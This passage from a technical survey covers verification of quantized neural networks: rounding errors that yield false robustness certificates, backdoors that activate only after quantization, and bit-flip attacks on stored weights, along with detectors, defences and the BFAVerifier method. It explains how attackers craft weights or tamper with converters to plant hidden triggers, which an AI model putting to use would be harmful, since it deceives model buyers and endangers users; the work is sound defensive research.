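Murray tested the more realistic case. He used a certifier that is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so neither its method nor its arithmetic could cause a false certificate. He took three 32-bit networks with ordinary rounding, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and searched around every certified test image for a misclassified image with whole-number brightness levels. He found none at the usual radii. False certificates existed for all three networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

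The result changed when Murray assumed that the attacker controls the weights. He modified the networks so that some internal values became very large and later cancelled. The cancellation is perfect in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The modified MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit picture within the certified radius that the network classified differently, which makes the certificate false. He found 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss such pictures.

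The danger depends mostly on who supplied the weights. Floating-point error is a minor concern at 32 bits if the supplier is honest, but a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic offers no protection against a supplier who may be hostile, even if the verifier is flawless.

### What integers settle

Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition as long as nothing overflows, so a bit-precise proof for a classifier that multiplies and adds only integers holds for every order. Jia and Rinard name quantization as one way to get verification that is both sound and complete.

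Overflow is easy to rule out for 8-bit networks with 32-bit registers. A signed 8-bit weight times an 8-bit input is at most 128 · 255 = 32,640 in size, so a 32-bit register can always hold the sum of about 65,000 such products, more than the 25,088 in the largest sum in VGGNet-16.

Machines without integer arithmetic can sometimes compute the exact totals too. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, so it can hold the exact sum of up to 514 products of an unsigned and a signed 8-bit integer. For longer sums, a developer who simulates the quantized network on a graphics processor may get a total slightly different from the device's.

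Jia and Rinard propose a rule for such cases. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact sum is then a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the error of any implementation is at most E, and

s₀·s₁ > 2E,

rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀·s₁ recovers the exact one. With s₀ = 1/16 and s₁ = 1/64, the multiples are 1/1024 apart, so an error of up to 1/4096 disappears completely. The rule needs a reliable value for E, but a very loose one will do.

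### What integers leave open

Between two layers, the device still has to multiply each total by a scaling factor and round the result. Suppose the total is 415 and the factor is 0.3. The exact product is 124.5, and the answer depends on several details:

- With a 64-bit factor, the computed product is exactly 124.5. A runtime that rounds ties to the nearest even number returns 124, and one that rounds them up returns 125.
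- With a 32-bit factor, the stored value of 0.3 is slightly too high. The product comes out just above 124.5, and both runtimes return 125.
- A chip without floating-point hardware may store the factor as a fraction such as 77/256, which gives about 124.8 and also returns 125.
- A runtime that cuts off the fraction returns 124 in all these cases.

A difference of one step in a neuron's output usually won't change the class, but the next layer multiplies that difference by a weight, and many neurons can differ at once.

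The widened limits in EQV's interval stage contain both 124 and 125, so a proof from that stage holds however the device breaks ties. A proof from its ILP stage may not. Cutting off the fraction can lower a value by almost one, so proofs from either stage would need wider limits to cover devices that do this.

Small registers are another problem. Two products of 127 and 255 add up to 64,770, but a signed 16-bit register ends at 32,767. Some arithmetic units saturate, which means they replace a total that is too large with the largest value they can hold. Order then matters again:

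- 30,000 + 10,000 saturates at 32,767, and subtracting 20,000 leaves 12,767.
- 30,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 gives 20,000.

Registers that wrap around, so that the number after 32,767 is −32,768, don't have this problem. They return 20,000 in both orders because the second step undoes the overflow of the first. Saturation usually causes a smaller error in a single total, but it makes the result depend on the order. A verifier must therefore either model the exact sequence or prove that no partial sum reaches the limit. Interval bounds are often enough to prove that the limit isn't reached.

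Finally, many "8-bit" networks keep a few layers in floating point, such as the first layer, a normalization step or the last layer, which produces the class scores. The results of these layers can depend on the order of addition, as described above, and rounding in the integer layers can enlarge the resulting errors, much as the step function does in a binarized network.

The experiments by Jia and Rinard and by Murray used floating-point networks, so their counts don't show how often two devices disagree about the same quantized image classifier in practice. Such disagreements are easy to look for, because two integer implementations of the same specification must agree in every bit, whereas two correct floating-point implementations may differ in the last digits. An engineer who compares all intermediate values on a few thousand images will notice most differences in the rules the two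 implementations follow, but this test can't rule out a difference that only rare inputs reveal.

### Verifying the program code

One remedy is to verify the program that the device runs. Programmers already use tools for this to find errors in device drivers and other software. These tools analyze C code, in which the order of operations and the type of every number are explicit.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small verification tasks with floating-point neural network code. The tasks range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For most tasks, the correct answer was known by construction, from exhaustive testing or from a counterexample. One task concerns the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about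 15.000003.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

(Manino and colleagues are also developers of ESBMC, but they used the version from an earlier competition unchanged.)

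Nearly all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't put an unsafe network on a device. The only false proofs were PeSCo's ten errors. Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose exact behaviour in C depends on the system. When Manino and colleagues supplied the MUSL library's code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka gave almost no wrong verdicts on the affected tasks. An integer classifier with ReLU needs none of these functions, so it would avoid this source of error.

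Network size is the harder limit. The average tool gave a correct verdict on 42% of single-layer tasks. On whole networks the figure was below 10% in every category, and it was zero for 35 tasks about the motion of aircraft, robots and oscillators. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks on one family of networks, and ten of those 16 involved layers of only four neurons. None of the tasks involves an image classifier, which would be even harder to verify because it has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

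Progress has also been uneven. Between its 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC went from 231 correct verdicts to 114, and from 10 wrong verdicts to none. Manino and colleagues conclude that verification at this level is feasible in principle, but that the tools can't yet handle the scale of the problem.

Code-level verification nevertheless suits small integer classifiers on microcontrollers better than these results suggest. The code specifies how the device rescales, rounds and saturates, so one proof would cover all three. The proof still depends on the compiler and the chip working correctly. Some settings let the compiler reorder floating-point sums, which would bring back the original problem for any layer that isn't quantized.

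### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray keeps the real-valued proof and adds an allowance for rounding. His method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the picture. If m is the margin at the original picture and ε the radius, measured here as Euclidean length, the usual certificate requires

m > L·ε.

Floating-point networks have no such constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two pictures are almost identical. Murray therefore calculates a separate limit E on the effect of rounding, at the original picture and everywhere in its neighbourhood, and requires

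m > L·ε + E.

With m = 2.0, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, m − Lε is 0.5. The certificate still holds if E is 0.1 but fails if E is 0.6. The reasoning is the same as for carrying a certificate over to a quantized copy, except that E here covers floating-point rounding instead of the conversion to integers.

The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual radii for the three manipulated networks. It can also run the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the error in the 32-bit calculation, which gives a smaller E. The table shows the certified accuracy of Murray's image networks.

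| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

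(EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.)

The allowance reduces certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The loss is larger there because E grows with the overall size of the input values, which is large for CIFAR-10 pictures compared with the radius. That radius is too small to cover even a change of one brightness level in every colour value. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

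ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, does much worse in its 32-bit mode. It certified 90.5% of the MNIST digits correctly but at most 0.02% of the images for each of the other four networks. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to a few minutes of preparation per network.

The method has three limitations on devices. It handles only fully connected networks so far, although Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions. It certifies nothing at 16 bits, the preferred format on many accelerators. The rounding unit at 16 bits is 1/2048, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the standard bound on the accumulated error is around 150% of the size of the terms. The method also assumes that the processor follows the floating-point standard. The textbook bound on the error of a sum holds for any order of addition,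 so a certificate based on it should still hold if the processor reorders the additions, but Murray leaves merged operations and chip-specific routines to future work.

The proof checker Rocq has checked the theory's proof, but the Python program that issues the certificates has been checked only by tests and by hand.

Szász reports that his group has also built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of addition. He calls the approach "uniquely capable" of bounding the errors that the group's own attack exploits. In February 2026 the work was still being prepared for publication, so there were no public figures on how large a network the approach can handle or how many certificates are lost by using it.

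### Hardware that calculates as precisely as needed

The opposite remedy is to make the device match the proof. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes hardware that works with real numbers to whatever precision each decision requires. It would produce the leading digits of a result first and stop once it had enough to decide. For ReLU, the main decision is whether the input is negative, and the leading digits often show that.

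A software version represents each number as a list of small 8-bit floating-point blocks. In one example network with 8.92 million comparisons, a single block was enough for 92.3% of them. No comparison in a convolutional layer with ReLU needed more than two blocks. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, needed more than one block in 18.3% of cases and once needed 1,151. Most of the long cases were exact ties, where no leading digit tells the two numbers apart and the calculation has to continue through every digit.

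The software version has considerable overhead, so Kushner and colleagues want to build the method into a systolic array, a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass results to their neighbours. They also plan to triplicate the circuits for the leading digits to protect against memory and hardware faults. Their three-page paper of July 2026 describes the hardware as work in progress and gives no measurements of speed, chip area or energy.

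The case for such hardware is weaker for classifiers that already use integer arithmetic. Devices run integer networks mainly because they are efficient, although Kushner and colleagues dismiss heavily quantized networks, along with the other known remedies, as too inefficient for practical use. The bit-precise proof still takes a lot of computation, but for the small classifiers that exact verifiers can handle, it already covers the integer arithmetic without a new kind of chip.

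## Backdoors that appear only after quantization

A supplier who can build a network that reacts to the order of addition can also build one that reacts to quantization, which changes the numbers much more. Rounding a weight between −1 and 1 to 8 bits can move it by about 0.004, more than 100,000 times as much as storing it as a 32-bit floating-point number can.

In this attack, the supplier delivers a full-precision image classifier with a dormant backdoor. The buyer inspects it, finds nothing wrong and converts it to integer form with a standard tool. The copy on the device then returns the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, appears in the picture.

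### Who has to control what

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, describe three parties. The trainer is malicious and has full control over training. The tester, for example the maintainer of a public model collection, searches the full-precision model for backdoors. The deployer trusts the tester's result, compresses the model and checks only its accuracy. The trainer succeeds if the two versions give these answers:

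| | Ordinary picture | Picture with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct class | Correct class |
| Quantized copy | Correct class | Attacker's class |

Accuracy tests use only images without the trigger, and a backdoor search on the original model does not test the quantized model. Both miss the case in which the quantized model receives an image with the trigger and outputs the attacker's class.

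An attacker who trains the model can plant the backdoor without access to the deployer's computer or influence over the conversion. The attacker only has to guess that the deployer will quantize the model, and roughly with which tool, which is easy because the common frameworks include 8-bit conversion. To use the backdoor, the attacker also has to find a product that contains the model and show it the trigger, a step that Tian and colleagues leave out of their study.

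*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons why buyers would inspect only the original model. One original may be converted for many devices with different number formats, so checking it once takes less work than checking every copy. Most backdoor detectors are also designed for floating-point models, and some need gradients, which a converted file doesn't readily provide.

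A model may contain such a backdoor even if its supplier is honest. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious, training a CIFAR-10 classifier. Within 350 rounds, the trigger's success rate in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81%, while it stayed below 20% in the floating-point model.

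### How rounding can separate two behaviours

Rounding maps many numbers to the same integer. In an example from Ma and colleagues, weights of 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. Many different original networks therefore produce the same quantized classifier. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same gap for language models, describes these originals as a box with one interval per weight. Two networks in the same box can classify the same picture differently. For example, a white square may determine one network's output and have no effect on the other's, even though the two networks are identical after quantization.

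Small rounding errors can have a large effect when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 36 weights, one for each pixel in a 6 by 6 square. In a network without a backdoor, rounding raises some weights and lowers others, so the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 2 integer steps in either direction. If every weight instead lies 0.4 steps above an integer, rounding lowers all of them and the errors add up to 14.4 steps. A white square, with all 36 pixels at full brightness, changes the neuron's input by the full amount. Yet no single weight has moved by more than half a step, so a buyer who compares the weights before and after conversion sees nothing unusual.

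### Trigger success before and after conversion

Hong and colleagues tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For three of the four kinds, the table shows how often the network assigned test images containing the trigger to the attacker's class.

| Dataset | Network | Floating point | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
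| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

On Tiny ImageNet, quantization raised the attack's success rate from 0.4–22% to 94–100%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on VGG16 failed at 8 bits and worked only at 4 bits, where rounding changes the weights more. The floating-point rates of 9% and 11% probably don't indicate a backdoor, because about a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to the attacker's target class. The rates of 22.1% and 29.3% are well above what a clean network would give, so in those two cases the backdoor was already partly active before quantization.

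Some of these attacks need no trigger. In one, the attacker chooses a single picture for the quantized copy to misclassify. In tests on ten such pictures, the 8-bit VGG16 assigned the attacker's label to all ten, ResNet18 to nine and MobileNetV2 to one. Accuracy on the whole test set stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the floating-point version's.

Ma and colleagues attacked the conversion tools that developers use, mainly TensorFlow Lite, which by 2020 was running on more than 4 billion mobile devices. They tested three networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The trigger worked on 0.2% to 1.0% of pictures before conversion and on 98.8% to 100% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a percentage point in every case. In a single test with PyTorch Mobile, the trigger worked on 99.5% of pictures after conversion. They reported the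 attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that adjusting the tool couldn't prevent it, because the weakness lies in post-training quantization itself.

### When the buyer chooses the sample images

The attacker can't know which sample images the buyer will use to set the scales. Tian and colleagues tested how much this matters by converting the same 8-bit models with three sets of 1,000 images. The sets came from the training data, a similar dataset (CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, Chinese traffic signs for German ones), and photographs of house numbers. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the trigger's success rate, in percent, over five models with different target classes.

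| Dataset | Network | Training images | Similar images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 94.7 ± 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.0 ± 37.2 | 78.9 ± 36.7 | 68.7 ± 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 96.1 ± 4.1 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 88.1 ± 19.8 | 79.4 ± 35.6 | 56.5 ± 37.3 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 1.2 |
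| Traffic signs | MobileNet | 73.9 ± 31.9 | 60.4 ± 43.2 | 67.8 ± 32.6 |

Tian and colleagues summarize the last column as success above 68% on CIFAR-10 and above 56% on traffic signs. These are the lowest averages, and success varies widely between models. An average of 80.0 with a deviation of 37.2 would result if four of the five attacks worked almost perfectly and the fifth almost completely failed. Such failures do little to protect a buyer, because an attacker can run the public converter on each model and publish only one in which the attack works.

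Ma and colleagues found no such sensitivity. Their ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 reached at least 99.7% whether the 100 sample images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the traffic signs. So a buyer can't rely on unusual sample images for protection.

### An attacker inside the converter

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack that doesn't need a malicious trainer. The original model has no backdoor. The attacker instead tampers with the conversion tool's rounding code, for instance through a fake software package or as an employee of a conversion service. The tampered code rounds some weights in the wrong direction. It uses only the few hundred unlabelled sample images that the buyer already supplies for the conversion.

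The table compares normal and tampered conversion for some of their networks. ViT is a small vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Bits | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, tampered | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 61.3% |
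| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |

The attack is generally weaker at 8 bits, where the quantization steps are smaller and rounding direction matters less. In the last row, it succeeds only by severely reducing the classifier's accuracy, which any accuracy test would reveal. The vision transformer is the worrying case because it lost almost no accuracy at the bit-width most devices use.

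Rounding explains only part of QURA's success. QURA also designs the trigger's pattern to suit the network, and on Tiny ImageNet this pattern made the unmodified, full-precision transformer choose the attacker's class for 30.9% of the pictures. The trigger therefore works partly like an ordinary adversarial sticker.

A buyer who still has the original model can check for this attack by converting the model again with a trusted copy of the tool, using the same settings and sample images, and comparing the integers. This works only if the conversion gives the same result each time. A mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, because some legitimate methods also depart from the nearest integer to preserve accuracy.

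### Backdoor detectors before and after conversion

Tian and colleagues tried two detectors on the full-precision models and found dormant backdoors much harder to detect than ordinary ones, though the detectors still caught some. MNTD is a classifier trained on thousands of networks, half of them with backdoors, to recognise which networks have one. With a threshold that flags at most a tenth of clean models, it caught between 24% and 68% of the models with a dormant backdoor, depending on network and dataset, compared with 36% to 98% for ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class, and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small pattern. It caught 17% of the models with a dormant backdoor on average.

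Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in the form that will run on the device. On quantized CIFAR-10 models, the backdoor detector MNTD gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one in 89% to 100% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Later results are less encouraging. In Ma and colleagues' tests, MNTD and another detector, ABS, missed the backdoor in the quantized models too. Neural Cleanse found it in four of nine. Ma and colleagues say MNTD failed because it reads the network's raw scores, which TensorFlow Lite returns as integers from −128 to 127. PyTorch, which Tian and colleagues used, normally converts the final scores back to real numbers, and this may explain why MNTD worked in their tests. STRIP, a detector that runs on the device, detected the trigger after conversion. It blends each incoming picture with others and flags the picture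 if the classifier's answer never changes.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on ordinary backdoors, which are active both before and after quantization. The detection rate was 20% in floating point and 0% at 8 bits, although the trigger still worked on more than 99% of pictures. The detectors were already poor in floating point. If each gave one verdict for each of the two datasets, 20% means two correct alarms out of ten, presumably both from Neural Cleanse. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs but failed on CIFAR-10.

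Neural Cleanse may have done better at 4 bits than at 8 because it needs gradients to search for a pattern. The 4-bit test rounded the weights but still calculated in floating point, where gradients are available, whereas real 8-bit integer code doesn't provide them. If this explains the difference, part of the problem is a software limitation, and a buyer could reduce it by running the detector on a floating-point program that imitates the integer network exactly. Ma and colleagues built such an emulator for TensorFlow Lite, but they doubt that ordinary buyers have the skill to do the same.

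Even a detector that works on integers catches only the kinds of trigger its designers had in mind. Neural Cleanse flagged most of Chen and colleagues' quantized models until the researchers adapted the trigger to evade it. Ma and colleagues made a backdoor that reacts to the trigger only in pictures of certain classes. It succeeded 97.5% of the time after quantization, and all four detectors they tried missed it.

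### Defences that disturb the rounding

A backdoor that depends on how weights round should be vulnerable to small changes in the weights before conversion. Ma and colleagues added slight random noise to two infected CIFAR-10 networks and then quantized them. Nearly every integer stayed the same or moved by one, but the noise removed the backdoor and left accuracy almost unchanged. With somewhat more noise, the backdoor came back, and it disappeared again only when accuracy also fell. They attribute its return to the stronger noise cancelling the fine adjustments they had used to hide the backdoor, so that the trigger began to work even in floating point.

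Hong and colleagues got the opposite result when they added noise as large as the changes quantization makes. The trigger still succeeded about 99% of the time at 8 bits. Their backdoors may resist noise better because a single model has to work at several bit-widths, so it can't depend on one exact set of integers. The amount of noise may also have been wrong, and Ma and colleagues' curve suggests that this is an easy mistake to make. A buyer doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure whether a given amount of noise has worked, which makes noise hard to recommend as the only defence.

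Changing the conversion method only sometimes weakened the backdoor. On Hong and colleagues' ResNet18, two methods that treat extreme values differently left the 8-bit backdoor intact. A third, OMSE, cut the backdoor's success rate to about 25% when it also clipped the intermediate values, but only to 88% without clipping. Chen and colleagues write that modifying the quantization algorithm is enough to mitigate the earlier attacks, but Hong and colleagues' results only partly support this. According to Pandey and Ye, EFRAP (2024) is a defence built specifically against these backdoors.

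Chen and colleagues present QURA as a way around such defences, because an attacker who controls the rounding doesn't have to predict it. The attacker has that control only if the buyer uses the tampered tool. The original model contains no backdoor, so converting it again with clean software avoids the problem.

Retraining has worked best against these backdoors. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ResNet18 on a small part of the training data, the trigger's success rate fell to 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about the rate expected by chance. Retraining only the last layer was not enough. Hong and colleagues object that a buyer with the data and computers to retrain could train a low-bit network from scratch, but fine-tuning on a small sample takes much less data and computation. The greater drawback for a verified classifier is that fine-tuning on clean images can destroy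 robustness, as Li and colleagues found, so any proof has to come after the fine-tuning.

### What a certificate can say about a trigger

A certificate for the original network can be correct and still give no protection, because the device runs only the quantized version, which the certificate doesn't cover. The attack requires the original to classify pictures with the trigger correctly, so a verifier could even prove the original robust around those pictures.

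A bit-precise proof about the quantized network usually doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it covers only small changes to an image and the trigger can make a large one. For example, a white square of 6 by 6 pixels sets 108 colour values to 255. A value of 120 changes by 135 levels, while the perturbation radii in this field rarely exceed 8 levels on colour images. The image with the trigger therefore lies far outside the neighbourhood that the proof covers. Certificates from randomised smoothing don't cover the trigger either. If the 108 values change by half the brightness range on average, the change has a Euclidean length of at least 5.2 (with brightness scaled from 0 to 1), while Lin and colleagues' method can certify a radius of at most about 0.95 with its usual noise.

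The single-picture attack shows a different gap. Either running the copy on that picture or attempting a proof there would expose the error, but the buyer doesn't know which picture to check.

A verifier can, in principle, check for patch triggers directly by fixing all pixels outside a square and letting those inside take any value from 0 to 255. If the quantized copy's margin stays positive over this whole set, no trigger in that square can change the answer for that picture. A square of 6 by 6 pixels has 729 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, so each picture needs 729 proofs. Most would probably fail, because the wide pixel ranges make the bounds loose and because a suitable patch can fool many networks that have no backdoor, so a failed proof would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

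Bounding the quantization error requires less, because the buyer only has to show that conversion didn't change the answer. Suppose the original correctly classifies a picture with the trigger by a margin of 6, but the copy assigns it to the attacker's class. Any sound error bound δ that covers this picture must then be above 3, so the margin isn't above 2δ and the certificate correctly doesn't carry over. Conversely, if the original's margin exceeds 2δ for every possible content of the square, the copy gives the same answers and no backdoor can have appeared there. But the bound has to cover pictures with the trigger. Like the robustness proof, a bound that covers only small neighbourhoods of ordinary test images misses them.

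Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's bounds hold for every input, so they cover all triggers without anyone having to guess their shape. Their correction also stops the backdoor from working, even if nobody has discovered it. If the copy gives the attacker's class while the original would not, the copy's margin can't exceed the bound for that class, so the device runs a more precise version and, if necessary, the original. The original returns the correct class because the attacker designed it to.

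The guarantee requires bounds for the exact copy on the device. It also requires that the original have no active backdoor, because an error bound shows only that conversion did not add one. The bigger obstacle is classifier size, because the attacks succeeded on VGG and ResNet classifiers for colour pictures, which are far larger than the digit classifiers for which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed their bounds.

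## Bit flips in the stored weights

A proof about the exact quantized classifier covers only the weights the verifier read. The device keeps its own copy in memory, and if a bit in that copy flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the device runs an unverified network. Hardware faults can cause these flips, and so can attackers, most often with Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so many times that bits in neighbouring rows change.

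### What one flip does to a number

In the usual encoding of signed 8-bit integers, the leftmost bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is 00000101. If its leftmost bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. At a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the rightmost bit instead would change the weight only from 0.05 to 0.04.

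A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The number 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, and the format stores the exponent −5 as 122, or 01111010. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Unless the input it multiplies is zero, the product is far larger than the rest of the weighted sum.

Quantization limits the damage from a bit flip but does not eliminate it. *SANAI* (2026) notes that flipping the sign bit of an integer weight moves the weight by half its range, so the result is still a value that another weight in the layer could have had.

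This limit applies only to 8-bit numbers, and integer classifiers usually store their biases in 32 bits. A bias has steps of s_w·s_x, the product of the weight and input scales. With scales of 0.01 and 0.02, a step is 0.0002, so flipping the bit worth 2³⁰ changes the bias by about 215,000. If the inputs range from 0 to 255 steps, flipping the top bit of a weight in the same layer changes the sum by at most 1.28 × 5.1, or about 6.5. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of a channel, so a large enough flip drives the whole channel to its clipping limit on every picture.

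Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the difference on six quantized convolutional networks, five of which classify images. They flipped random bits and recorded the squared change in the output scores. On average, this change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias tensor (a layer's list of biases) as for one in a typical 8-bit weight tensor. For ResNet18, the median accuracy loss was 75 percentage points for a flip in the 32-bit numbers and zero for one in the 8-bit numbers.

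The 8-bit tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of these networks' parameter bits, so a random fault will usually land where it does little harm, but an attacker can target the remaining bits.

### What BFAVerifier proves

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present BFAVerifier as the first framework that can prove that no successful bit-flip attack exists. The attacker in their model may choose any one parameter, a weight or a bias, and flip up to n of its bits. BFAVerifier tries to prove that

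for every input x′ in the region and every such choice of flips, the altered network still gives x′ the correct class.

With n = 0, this is ordinary local robustness. With a radius of 0, it concerns a single picture and only the weights vary.

In a small example from the paper, a classifier with 4-bit weights gives an input a score of 0 for the first class and −0.14 for the second. One output weight is the integer −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one of its bits can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. Only flipping the top bit, which gives 7, changes the predicted class, because it raises the second score to 1.

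The obvious method is to build every altered network and verify each one separately. There are 8 ways to flip one bit in an 8-bit number, 36 ways to flip one or two, and 162 ways to flip up to four. For a network with 129,900 parameters, allowing up to four flips in any single parameter gives about 21 million networks to verify.

### Treating a weight as a set of values

BFAVerifier's first stage avoids most of this work by checking many flips of a parameter at once. Take the weight 5 again, with one flip allowed. It can become 4, 7, 1, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. An interval from −123 to 69 would contain all of these, but also 184 integers that the weight can never take. The analysis therefore proceeds in steps:

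1. It separates the values by sign, which gives the range from 1 to 69 and the single value −123.
2. For each range, it computes output bounds that hold for every input in the region *and* every weight in the range.
3. If the bounds don't prove the property, it cuts the range in the middle and tightens both halves around the values that can occur, here 1 to 21 and 37 to 69.
4. It continues until it has proved every part or until a single value fails, in which case it marks the parameter as undecided.

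The bounds are linear functions of the inputs, as in the verifiers for real-valued models. The new part is a rule for multiplying a neuron by a weight that is itself uncertain. Zhang and colleagues bound the ReLU and the multiplication together, which gives tighter bounds than treating them separately.

They compared this stage with the one-network-at-a-time method on 28 digit classifiers, sampling up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. For the 8-bit networks, the time fell from about 488 hours on a graphics processor to 15. Grouping the flips did not reduce precision. At 8 bits, the first stage proved 99.0% of the sampled parameters safe against one flip on the unchanged picture, and 95.2% safe against four flips at a radius of 4 grey levels.

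### The exact stage

BFAVerifier passes the undecided parameters to a MILP solver. Every possible flip gets a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. For the weight 5, the altered weight is

5 − δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 8δ₄ + 16δ₅ + 32δ₆ + 64δ₇ − 128δ₈.

The δ variables of all the undecided parameters must add up to 1, so the solver has to choose exactly one alteration. It looks for an input and an alteration that together produce a wrong class. Any such pair it finds is a working attack. If it proves that no such pair exists, the classifier tolerates every flip in the model.

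In this model, only the parameters are quantized. Zhang and colleagues assume the device converts the stored integers back to real numbers and does the rest in floating point, so the proof isn't bit-precise for a device that computes with integers throughout.

### Which classifiers tolerate a flip

The largest networks that BFAVerifier could fully check within an hour per task were MNIST classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 100 neurons (109,700 and 129,900 parameters). Zhang and colleagues used 20 images for each network and confirmed that all were robust before any flip. Each table entry combines the two architectures, for a total of 40 tasks, and gives the numbers proved / refuted / undecided.

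| Radius | Flips allowed | 4-bit networks | 8-bit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 0 + 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 / 0 |
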